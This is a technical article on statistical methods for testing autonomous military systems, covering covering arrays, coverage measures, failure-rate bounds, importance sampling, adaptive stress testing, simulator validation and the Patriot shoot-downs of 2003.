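A covering array is a list of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once, or every triple, or every larger group up to a chosen size. Four factors with two settings each make 16 combinations, but five runs include every pair:

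| Run | Light | Ground | Terrain | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Open | Clear |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Wooded | Jammed |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Wooded | Jammed |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Open | Jammed |
| 5 | Night | Wet | Wooded | Clear |

The table covers every pair of conditions, such as night with dry ground or day with jamming, but not every triple. For example, no run takes place at night on open ground with a clear radio.

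The saving is much greater with more factors because each run covers many pairs at once. Fifteen factors with four settings make 1,680 pairs of settings, and a single run contains 105 of them. Sixteen runs would be enough if they never repeated a pair, but some repetition is unavoidable. Except in the simplest cases, mathematicians generally don't know the smallest possible array, as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains. Published arrays typically have between about two and four times the theoretical minimum:

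| Groups of settings to include | Number of groups | Fewest conceivable runs | Likely runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,680 | 16 | 30 to 60 |
| Every triple | 29,120 | 64 | 130 to 260 |
| Every group of four | 349,440 | 256 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Every full combination | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion |

The number of runs grows slowly with the number of factors. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists arrays that cover every combination of settings for any four factors when each factor has six settings. The array for 15 factors has 5,024 runs, compared with 470 billion possible combinations, and the array for 30 factors has 7,473. Adding settings increases the number of runs much faster. With ten settings per factor instead of six, the same coverage takes at least 10,000 runs.

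Such arrays are worthwhile if failures depend on only a few factors at a time, as they seem to in ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier collections. In one of these, drawn from recalls of medical devices, tests of every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the 109 faults that were described well enough to analyze, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions and none needed more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule, and its *Our Research Program* reports that the rule holds across thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of every group of four to six settings as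 "effectively exhaustive", though they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

Most of these data come from conventional software. The nearest case to an autonomous system is the Remote Agent, which planned operations aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Kuhn and colleagues report that tests covering every pair of parameter values found more than 80% of the bugs that made its planner produce incorrect plans or none, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

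The records may also understate complicated failures. Engineers can only count the conditions behind a failure they have noticed and explained, and 233 of the 342 medical recalls lacked the detail needed to do so. A fault that appears only when eight conditions combine would be among the hardest to explain. Kuhn and colleagues add that the approach may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. The software in a patrol vehicle that has been updating its map for three weeks depends on that order.

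Neural networks weaken the case further. Conventional programs contain branches such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2", and each branch usually depends on a few values. An image classifier combines thousands of pixel values at once, and there is no similar reason to expect its errors to depend on six or fewer of them. Its errors can also be intermittent. Suppose a drone misidentifies a truck in 10% of missions that combine dust, dusk and jamming. An array with 200 runs would include that combination about three times, so it would have about a 27% chance of revealing the fault.

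### Measuring coverage

Testers can also count which pairs and triples of settings their completed trials included. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the untested share as a guide to the remaining risk. If testers choose 300 trials at random, with all four settings of each of the 15 factors equally likely, they will cover practically every pair, 99% of triples, 69% of groups of four and about 7% of groups of six.

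Each mission contains 455 triples, so even if the tests have covered just over 99% of all possible triples, a new mission chosen the same way will contain about four that no test has included. This may be harmless, since most triples have no special effect, but 99% coverage is very different from a 1% chance of meeting something new.

For machine learning, the useful comparison is between the training data and the conditions of use. Suppose a network is trained on pictures of deserts by day and by night and of forests by day. The training data cover three of the four pairs of terrain and time of day, but not forest at night. With ten labelled factors of four settings each, there are 720 possible pairs. If 600 of them occur in service and the training data contain 540 of those, the other 10% are missing from the training data. Testers can collect pictures of the missing pairs or forbid missions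 that involve them.

This count is better than code coverage, the usual software measure of how much of a program's code runs during testing, because processing a single picture runs nearly all the code of a typical image classifier. But the count depends on labels that people chose. If every training picture of a tank came from one camera, the network may have learned to recognise the camera, and nobody will notice unless "camera" is one of the factors.

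### Finding failures and bounding them

Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target whenever dust, dusk and jamming coincide. In service, 10% of missions have dust, 10% happen at dusk and 5% involve jamming, all independently, so the drone fails on one mission in 2,000. A test of 300 randomly chosen service missions would have only a 14% chance of triggering the failure. An array of 200 runs that includes every combination of three conditions is certain to trigger it.

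The array gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, however. About three of its 200 runs would fail, or 1.5%, which is 30 times the rate in service. For a fault that occurs in common conditions, the array would underestimate the rate. Even if all 200 runs succeeded, the rule of three would not bound the failure rate in service, because the array's mix of conditions differs from the mix in use. A clean result would still make it more likely that the software has no fault of the kind the array can detect, which is useful evidence for a prior.

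The difference also shows up in simpler tests. Suppose testers run 15 trials in each of 20 conditions, 300 in total, and see no failures. If each condition accounts for a twentieth of all missions, the 95% bound on the overall failure rate is 1%, even if all the risk lies in one condition. Each condition has only 15 trials, so the bound on its own failure rate is 18%. That bound applies to all 20 at once, because if any condition had a failure rate above 18%, the chance of seeing no failures in the whole test would be under 5%.

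Now suppose half of all missions fall in one condition. That condition could have a failure rate of 18% and still get through its 15 trials 5% of the time, and the overall rate would then be half of 18%, or about 9%. The same 300 trials support very different bounds for different patterns of use:

| How the drone is used | 95% bound on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Equally in all 20 tested conditions | 1.0% |
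| 10% of missions in one condition, the rest spread equally | 1.8% |
| 50% in one condition, the rest spread equally | 9% |
| All in one condition | 18% |
| 10% in an untested condition, the rest spread equally | 11% |

Demonstrating a failure rate below 1% in each of the 20 conditions would take 299 trials in every one, or 5,980 in all.

### When use differs from the test

If testers know the operational profile, they can correct for a mismatch. The method comes from sample surveys, where statisticians weight each group by its share of the population. In a test, u is the share of future missions in a condition, n is the number of trials there and f is the number of failures. The estimated failure rate in service is the sum, over all conditions, of

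u × f / n

Suppose the 300 trials produced three failures, all among the 15 trials in dust. The raw failure rate is 1%. If dust accounts for half of all missions, the weighted estimate is 0.5 × 3/15, or 10%. If dust accounts for 1% of missions, the weighted estimate is 0.2%. The National Research Council describes a similar average for hit rates, with weights that reflect how often each scenario occurs and its military importance. Weighting by importance can be sensible for a score, but the result is no longer a failure rate.

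Re-weighting makes the sample less informative. Survey statisticians measure the loss with an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Each trial's weight is its condition's share of missions divided by that condition's share of trials. When half the missions are in dust, the 300 trials have an effective sample size of about 57. Putting 57 into the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 5%, but the correct bound is 9%. The 5% is too low because the effective sample size assumes that outcomes vary about equally in every condition, when all the risk could lie in dust.

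With no failures, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the profile, so testers need the bound instead. They look for the worst set of failure rates that would still have a 5% chance of producing a clean test. When one condition dominates, this works out at roughly

3 × (share of missions in that condition / trials in that condition)

Testers can also use the formula to decide how to divide trials among conditions. If they expect half of all missions to take place in dust, they can run 150 trials there and eight in each of the other 19 conditions, for a total of 302. This brings the overall bound back to about 1%, but the bound for each of the less common conditions is 31%.

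The National Research Council asked whether eight trials should be split evenly, with two each in desert, tropics, Arctic and mountains, or weighted toward the desert, with five there and one in each of the others. The panel left the question open. If no trial fails and missions are spread equally across the four environments, the upper bound on the failure rate is 31% for the even split and 47% for the desert-heavy one. If half the missions are in the desert, the bounds are 40% and 33%. In both cases the plan closer to the mission profile gives the tighter bound, but eight trials are too few for a good bound under either plan.

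Testers who expect some failures can estimate the failure rate more precisely by testing more in conditions where outcomes vary more. In survey sampling, the most precise plan makes the number of trials in each condition proportional to the condition's share of missions times the standard deviation of the outcome. For the drone that fails once in 10,000 uses in clear air and once in 100 in dust, with 5% of uses in dust, the best plan puts about a third of the flights in dust. Estimating the overall failure rate with a standard error of 20% then takes about 15,000 flights, compared with about 42,000 if the flights follow the profile. The plan requires a rough idea of both failure rates beforehand, and 15,000 flights is still far more than most programmes can afford.

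All this assumes that someone knows the profile. A planner who can say only that between 10% and 50% of missions will be in dust should use the least favourable value, which gives 9% in the 20-condition example. Dust on a test range may also differ from dust on a battlefield. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, cites a 2016 workshop report by Ahner and Parson of the Air Force Institute of Technology on the need for better ways to make training data, simulations and test environments realistic.

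### Conditions nobody has met

Weighting cannot account for a condition missing from the list. The National Academies consider it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. Testers can at least estimate how often a system will meet conditions missing from their list, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

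Suppose observers record 300 missions in an exercise and sort them into types by terrain, weather, target and enemy action. If 24 types appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next mission is of a new type is 24/300, or 8%. This is the fraction of missions whose type does not appear among the other 299.

If another ten types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 12% for the estimate. At 8%, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the next ten missions will be of a type missing from the exercise.

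Unless testers have some reason to think the drone will cope with new types of mission, an 8% chance of meeting one means they can't bound its overall failure rate below about 8%, even if it never fails in any known type. They may well have such a reason. For example, a drone that has worked in light rain and heavy rain will probably work in moderate rain, even if testers classify moderate rain as a new type.

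The estimate therefore depends on how finely the observers sort missions into types. It is 100% if they record the temperature to the nearest degree and the position to the nearest metre, because every mission is then unique, and zero if they put all 300 missions in one type. The types should be broad, but not so broad that the drone's behaviour varies much within one. For a neural network, nobody may know where the boundaries between such types lie. The earlier method for unknown kinds of failure has a similar weakness.

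The estimate also requires test missions to arise as they would in service, so it is meaningless for a covering array, whose runs testers deliberately make different from one another. Exercises are a reasonable guide to patrols and supply runs but a poor one to the first week of a war, when both sides may be using weapons for the first time.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

An enemy can make an uncommon condition common. If jamming occurs in 1% of exercises and the enemy discovers that it confuses the drone, jamming may occur in most missions a week later, and an average weighted by the old frequencies no longer applies. If the enemy can create any of the 20 tested conditions at will, the relevant bound is the 18% for a single condition. If the enemy finds a condition the testers never listed, the trials give no bound on the failure rate in that condition.

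An enemy that discovers one fault may also be able to exploit it across a whole force. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. If each of 100 drones has an independent one-in-100 chance per day of attacking the wrong target, the force will make one such attack a day on average and almost never more than five. If all 100 instead share a fault that an enemy triggers on one day in 100, the average is the same, but all 100 attack the wrong target on that day.

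Testers can look for weaknesses an enemy might exploit by having a team try to defeat the system or by searching automatically in simulation. If the team finds nothing, that shows only that any weakness is hard to find with the team's time and tools. A government with more of both may still find one. Porter and colleagues suggest also measuring how quickly an adversary can develop a way to exploit a system, compared with how quickly its owners can counter it. If the enemy needs a month and the owners need a week, the fleet spends most of its service time with no known exploit that works against it. But each counter changes the software, so the count of trials without failure starts again.

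### Restricting the operating domain

Since testers cannot cover every condition, commanders can limit the system to those that testers have covered. Reducing each of the 15 factors from four permitted settings to two cuts the number of combinations from 1.07 billion to 32,768. It also concentrates the trials. The table shows a fixed budget of 300 clean trials, split equally:

| Permitted conditions | Trials in each | 95% bound for any one condition |
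|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 18% |
| 10 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% |

When the test budget is limited, restricting the conditions in which a system may operate is probably the most effective step, because testers don't have to estimate failure rates in the excluded conditions. The restrictions also make the system less useful. A drone that may fly only by day, in clear air and over one type of terrain will stay on the ground for much of a campaign, and commanders will be under pressure to widen the limits before anyone has run the extra tests.

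The restriction works only for conditions that the owner controls or can observe before launch. A commander can choose the hour, the area and the type of target, and can wait for fog to clear, but cannot rule out the enemy jamming after launch. If the drones were grounded whenever jamming was present, the enemy could easily ground them by jamming. Onboard safeguards can make a system stop or turn back when conditions change, but only if the system detects the change, and it may not detect an unfamiliar condition.

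Porter and colleagues propose widening the domain in steps for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare this to the training of hospital doctors, who learn every skill but at first practise only the least risky ones, under supervision. The services would field a drone's safest function first, such as watching an area. On each mission the drone would also record what it would have done with the functions it may not yet use, such as choosing a target. If its choices prove sound, it would gain more functions and need less supervision.

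This plan is appealing because the trials come from real missions, so nobody has to guess the profile. Fifty drones that each record four target choices a week would produce about 10,000 in a year, which a test range could hardly match. If analysts checked every choice and found no wrong targets, the upper bound on the rate of wrong choices would be about three in 10,000, provided the choices were independent and the software had not changed.

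The record would still be incomplete. A drone that only watches never encounters the effects of its own attack, such as smoke, fleeing vehicles and return fire. Analysts may be unable to determine afterwards what a distant vehicle was. An enemy also has little reason to put out decoys for a drone that cannot shoot, and may start only when the drone is allowed to fire.

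## Simulation and automated search for failures

A simulator runs a system's software in a modelled world, so testers can stage fog, jamming or a friendly aircraft in the line of fire as often as they like. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, simulations that run faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios, far more than any live programme could fly. Rare failure rates can still be hard to measure, because very rare failures take a lot of computation to reach even in simulation, and the simulated world differs from the real one.

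*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) separates three aims of simulated testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the last gives a failure rate. A search program can steer simulated ships into a hundred collisions without showing how often real ships would collide.

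### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each simulated mission at random from the operational profile and counts the failures. If the failure rate is p, n runs produce about np failures, give or take √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). An estimate accurate to 10% therefore needs about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. By the rule of three, a failure-free test needs only 3/p runs to bound the rate at p.

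Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target whenever the error in one of its sensors exceeds five standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens on 2.9 missions in 10 million, and plain simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate the rate to within 10%. At one minute a mission, those runs would take one machine 666 years and 10,000 machines 24 days, and testers would have to repeat them after every significant software change. Faster computers would help only if the drone's software can run faster than real time, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns that some decision software may lose realism when testers speed it up.

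Aviation researchers have run simulations on this scale. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system designed to replace TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports results from the largest set of simulated encounters, about 75 million. Two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically in 3.6 encounters per 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS. If every encounter counted equally, ACAS X had about 27,000 of these near collisions, enough to estimate its rate to within about 1% of its value.

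That precision applies only to the encounters in the set. The same version of ACAS X had a rate of 1.7 per 10,000 in another set, of six million encounters, and 187 per 10,000 in a third, of 100,000 encounters. The choice of encounters changed the failure rate about a hundredfold, far more than the choice between ACAS X and TCAS did.

### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. This is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of condition x in service, and g(x) its probability in the simulation. Each failure counts with a weight of f(x)/g(x), and the estimated failure rate after n runs is

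(1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over all runs that failed

If a condition appears 1,000 times more often in the simulation than in service, a failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The resulting estimate of the failure rate is correct on average, provided that the simulation has some chance of producing every condition in which the system can fail.

For the drone, testers could draw sensor errors from a normal distribution centred on five standard deviations instead of zero. About half the runs then fail. Testers weight each failure by e^(12.5 − 5x), where x is the error in standard deviations, so a failure at 5.2 counts as 1.4 millionths of a failure and one at 6 as 0.025 millionths. The average over all runs is 2.9 in 10 million, as before, but testers need fewer than 600 runs instead of 350 million to reach 10% accuracy. At one minute a run, that takes less than ten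 hours on one machine.

A well-designed sampler saves more simulation runs as failures become rarer. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p with plain simulation, where p is the failure probability, but only as a power of the logarithm of 1/p with a well-designed sampler.

Real systems depend on far more than one sensor error, so testers rarely know in advance where to centre the sampler. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to find the dangerous conditions, an approach known in self-driving car research as accelerated evaluation. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses such a learned sampler on problems with many uncertain inputs and reports a large gain in efficiency over plain simulation.

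### Failures the sampler never reaches

Suppose the drone also attacks the wrong target when the sensor error falls below minus 4.5 standard deviations. This happens on 3.4 missions in a million, which raises the true failure rate to 3.7 in a million. A sampler centred on plus five draws such an error about once in 10^21 runs, so its estimate will stay at 2.9 in 10 million, about 13 times too low.

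The results would look normal, with half the runs still failing and an estimated margin of error still about 10% after 600 runs. Arief and colleagues prove more generally that when a sampler misses one of two failure regions, its estimate will very probably settle on the rate for the region it covers, and the error calculated from the runs will not reveal the omission.

A sampler that drew half its errors around plus five and half around minus 4.5 would give the right answer in about 940 runs, but testers would have to know that the second region exists. To be sure of an accurate estimate, they have to find the most likely failure in every separate region. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that this can take an impractical amount of computation when there are many variables. The paper also argues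 that missing a minor region may do little harm. If the drone's second region began at minus seven instead of minus 4.5, leaving it out would change the answer by less than a thousandth of one per cent. However, testers cannot know whether a region is minor if they have not found it.

Plain simulation can partly check whether the sampler missed a failure region. In three million plain runs, the drone would be expected to fail about once if the only failure region were above plus five, and 11 times if there were also one below minus 4.5. The check needs far fewer than 350 million runs, but it can reveal only missed regions much more likely than the one the sampler covers.

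Arief and colleagues propose a method that gives an upper bound on the failure rate instead of an estimate. Testers simulate missions and train a neural network to separate conditions that cause failure from those that do not. They then enlarge the predicted failure region until it includes every condition they cannot rule out, and use importance sampling to calculate its probability. A poor network makes the bound looser but does not make it too low.

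The guarantee holds only if making a condition worse never turns a failure into a success. This assumption is reasonable for braking distance on an icy road, but decision-making software may not behave so consistently. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that existing autopilots can pass a critical test and fail a less critical one. Eight autopilots in its experiments lacked the consistency that worst-case testing relies on. For such software, the upper bound could also be too low.

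### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. A search program controls the random events in a simulator, such as the pilots' manoeuvres in an aircraft encounter. The program loses points for choosing improbable events. If a run ends without a failure, it also loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. Over many runs it learns which choices score well, so it moves towards failures that ordinary events could cause.

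The program does not need access to the internals of the software it is testing. In the 2018 study, the researchers had a prototype of ACAS X only as compiled code. Their program chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and could return to any moment in a run by replaying the same seeds.

An automated search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, found near collisions in 18. It also found them in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

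In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the pilots took to react to the first instruction, so the instruction no longer suited their positions. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X instructed all three to climb at the same rate, which left them level with one another as they converged. The developers already knew about that fault and were working on it.

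The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. Among 27,000 simulated flight paths from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 in which only ACAS X allowed a near collision, and the reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS did. A military programme could use the same technique after each software update to look for failures that the old version would have avoided.

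These counts are not failure rates. The 18 near collisions in 100 encounters measure how well the search worked on encounters that the researchers had already set up to be dangerous. The program gives each path a likelihood, but this is a probability density (5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near collision). Analysts can use these densities to rank failures but cannot add them up into a probability per flight. The ranking depends on the simulator, which assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. The simulator also left out the early alerts that pilots receive about nearby traffic, so it probably made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

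A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because the failure may not exist or the program may have missed it. For example, Sitorus and colleagues trained a program to steer two ships towards a third, which had an automatic collision-avoidance system. The program caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, the same program caused only 19 collisions. After further training on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 of the 100 situations.

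Much of the fall in collisions from 68 to 19 came from using a search program trained on the old version, so an engineer could overestimate how much safer the change had made the ship. Retraining the search program is slow, with training runs in the study generally taking more than five days on 64 processor cores.

The choice of search method also affects which failures testers find. Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, and in one situation only the one that performed worst overall found a collision, by taking a wide approach and then turning sharply. Testers who use only one search method should expect to miss some failures that another would find.

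### Boundary search

Boundary search maps the conditions in which a system's performance changes from good to bad. Testers simulate a range of missions, fit a statistical model to predict the results of others, and then run more simulations where the predictions change fastest.

An uncrewed underwater vehicle might avoid obstacles in weak currents and hit them in strong ones, with the threshold somewhere between 0 and 4 knots. If each run halves the remaining range, ten runs locate the threshold to within 0.004 knots. Ten runs at random current speeds would narrow it to a range of about 0.7 knots on average.

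Testers can turn a boundary into a failure rate by combining it with the operational profile. If the threshold is 2.5 knots and the current exceeds that on 1% of missions, the vehicle fails on 1% of missions. This works only if the testers have found every boundary. If a control fault also makes the vehicle fail between 1.2 and 1.3 knots, halving the range will probably miss it, because the method assumes that a vehicle that copes with 2 knots will cope with any weaker current. The inconsistent autopilots show that this assumption can be wrong.

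US naval test facilities use a boundary-search program called the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for uncrewed underwater vehicles. It searches simulations for environmental conditions that trigger faults in a vehicle's safety behaviour. Engineers have used it to design field tests, which they checked on real hardware at the Navy's Keyport facility. Choosing live tests is probably the best use of boundary search, because a range that can run only a few should run the ones most likely to expose a fault. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the tool as a resource and warns that boundary search needs sufficiently representative models.

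### The gap between the simulator and the world

The drone's failure rate of 2.9 in 10 million assumes that sensor errors follow a normal distribution even at five standard deviations, where few engineers will have any data. If jamming tripled the spread of the errors on one mission in 1,000, the failure rate would rise roughly 170-fold, to about 48 in a million. No sampling method would reveal this increase if the simulator did not include jamming.

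The effect of such gaps on a bound is simple to derive. Suppose testers run every live mission in the simulator as well, under the same conditions. A live failure either also occurs in the simulator or does not, so

P(live failure) = P(both fail) + P(live failure, simulated success)

The probability that both fail cannot be greater than the probability that the simulated mission fails. Therefore

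P(live failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulator wrongly reports success)

The live failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the chance that a mission succeeds in simulation but fails live. Ten million simulated missions without a failure bound the simulated failure rate at 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. Bounding the second term requires comparing the simulator with live missions. If testers fly 60 matched missions and every live outcome matches the simulated one, the 95% bound on that term is 4.9%, so the bound on the live failure rate is about 5%.

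Sixty live missions without a failure would have given the same 5% bound with no simulator. Running ten billion simulated missions instead of ten million would not lower the bound. To lower it to one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 matched live missions, as many as they would need without simulation.

Prior knowledge of the simulator can reduce that number, as prior knowledge of the drone did. Under the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who can justify 90% prior confidence that the simulator wrongly predicts success at most once in 10,000 missions needs 830 matched missions without a disagreement instead of about 3,000.

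Testers can also measure the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. If it reproduces at least 86% of them, the live failure rate cannot exceed the simulated rate divided by 0.86, and ten million clean runs would bound it at about 3.5 in 10 million. Testers could support the 86% figure by replaying 20 real failures of earlier versions in the simulator, provided it reproduced every one.

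The argument depends on future failures resembling the 20 old ones. This is plausible for engine faults or navigation errors, which engineers can model from physics and which occur often enough to collect. It is much less plausible for wrong-target attacks, because a programme may have no real ones to replay, and a neural network may react to details of a real scene that the simulator leaves out.

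Simulators can also predict success for actions that fail in reality. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) finds this tendency in world models, which are simulators that learn from recordings to predict the results of a robot's actions. In one evaluation, retraining raised the share of failures that the model recognised three-quarters of the way through a task from 53% to 70%, with the detection threshold set so that 10% of successful attempts would also count as failures. The evaluation used attempts from the training data, so results on new tasks could be worse.

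### Combining simulated and live runs

Several recent methods use a small number of live runs to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present one called SureSim. Its basic estimate is

average of all simulated results + average of (live result − simulated result) over the matched runs

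Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 60 matched runs, it succeeds 88% of the time in the simulator and 80% of the time live. Subtracting this difference of 8 percentage points from 90% gives an estimated live success rate of 82%. The simulated runs reduce the uncertainty only if the differences between matched results vary less than the live results.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 matched trials and at least 700 further simulated ones. With one control program, the simulator's scores correlated at 0.72 with the live scores, and the 90% confidence interval for the robot's average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Narrowing it as much with live trials alone would have taken over a quarter more effort on hardware. Increasing the number of simulated runs from about 5,000 to 50,000 brought almost no further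 improvement.

*Sim2Val* (2025) uses a related method, called control variates, to evaluate self-driving cars. The correction depends on the correlation between simulated and live results. With unlimited simulation, the method can in theory save a share of the live runs equal to the square of the correlation. For one measure, the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 matched real samples gave as much precision as 807 real samples alone. The table compares the results with this theoretical limit:

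| Study and task | Correlation | Theoretical limit on live runs saved | Live runs saved in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Val*, distance at intersections | 0.995 | 99% | 83% |
| Badithela and colleagues, first control program | 0.72 | 52% | over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues, second program, four starting positions | 0.59 | 35% | over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues, second program, three starting positions | −0.05 | under 1% | none |

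SureSim saves less than the limit partly because its confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals from control variates can be too narrow when there are few matched runs. In their experiments, adding simulated runs could make those intervals contain the true value less often.

These savings apply to averages of scores that vary from run to run. Rare failure rates are harder to estimate because nearly every result is a success. Suppose a drone fails once in 10,000 missions, and its simulator produces failures at the same rate and reproduces 90% of the live ones. The correlation is then about 0.9, and estimating the live rate to within 10% takes about 190,000 matched live missions, instead of the million needed without the simulator. That is still far more than any weapons programme could fly.

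Simulators are more useful for choosing live tests than for replacing them. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with simulated results and uses each batch of more accurate tests to learn where the simulator can be trusted. It then picks the next batch from conditions that are likely to cause failure and differ from those already tried. On tasks that included driving and a real four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives with the same number of accurate tests. In two of the four tasks, the accurate test was itself a simulation.

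Because the method searches for conditions that cause failure, the share of its tests that fail will usually be much higher than the failure rate in service. Testers should therefore not use its results to estimate a failure rate.

### The Pentagon's test cycle

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends alternating large batches of fast simulations with small numbers of more accurate tests. Testers start with a single component, such as the target-recognition software and its camera, and run it through a large batch of simulated conditions. They set aside the conditions in which it is certain to fail or succeeds easily, because further tests would teach them little. They then run the remaining conditions in slower, more accurate tests, and eventually in live trials.

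If the accurate tests agree with the batch, the testers add more components or a wider range of conditions. If they disagree, the likely cause is a flaw in the less accurate model or its assumptions, so engineers repair the model and rerun the batch. The testers repeat this cycle until they are testing the whole system under realistic conditions. The guidebook treats the results as part of a larger argument for safety and says that simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

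This is a sensible way to find faults with few live trials, but it leaves a gap in the evidence for a failure rate. The accurate tests concentrate on conditions in which the simulator gives mixed results, so the cycle will not reveal false predictions of success in the conditions rated as easy. Suppose the simulator rates 90% of missions as easy and the testers fly all 60 of their live missions in the other 10%. They will have no live evidence about most of the drone's future use. If they instead flew 20 of the 60 on randomly chosen easy missions and the results all agreed with the simulator, they could bound the chance of a false success in easy missions at 14%, which is weak but more than the cycle as described provides.

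If engineers use live runs to correct the simulator, those runs cannot also show that the corrected simulator is accurate, because the engineers adjusted it to fit them. The count of matched runs has to start again, as the count of failure-free trials does after a software fix.

The guidebook sensibly advises testers to check simulators by comparing the spread of simulated and live results as well as their averages, and to use government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer. It also notes that programmes may lack detailed data for building the models, contractors may not share the software that the simulator needs to run, and the model's assumptions may not match real conditions.

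There can also be too few live events to check a simulation meaningfully. Even if the Navy's ship-defence simulation had matched all four live events available to check it, the 95% upper bound on the chance that it wrongly predicts a successful defence would be 53%.

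## Records of systems in military service

A system in service encounters real weather, friendly traffic and enemies, and over a few years it can build up more exposure than any test budget could cover. The Patriot air-defence system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq is probably the best-documented record of dangerous failures by a highly automated weapon.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires guided missiles at them. In Iraq it was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The United States and four allies deployed about 60 fire units. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, these units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed at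 least eight. They also shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the Tornado was hit while returning to its base in Kuwait at night, just after it began to descend. Patriot's software classifies the objects it tracks by flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answer a radio challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the aircraft did not answer the challenge. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired, following their rules of engagement.

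Several safeguards had failed or were missing. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide view of the airspace. The software's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the battery's crew had waited before firing, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

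Patriot crews made the decision to fire, but the label the software chose left them little to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

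### One record, four failure rates

Two shoot-downs in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. After two failures, the 95% upper bound is about 6.3 divided by the exposure, instead of 3, so the bound is 1.5 in 10,000 flights. Other ways of measuring exposure give very different rates for the same two events. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of 11. The Defense Science Board pointed out that 60 fire units and 41,000 flights gave millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. The last column of the table applies the example figures in the Pentagon's *System Safety* standard to each rate, and gives the resulting risk for a catastrophic accident:

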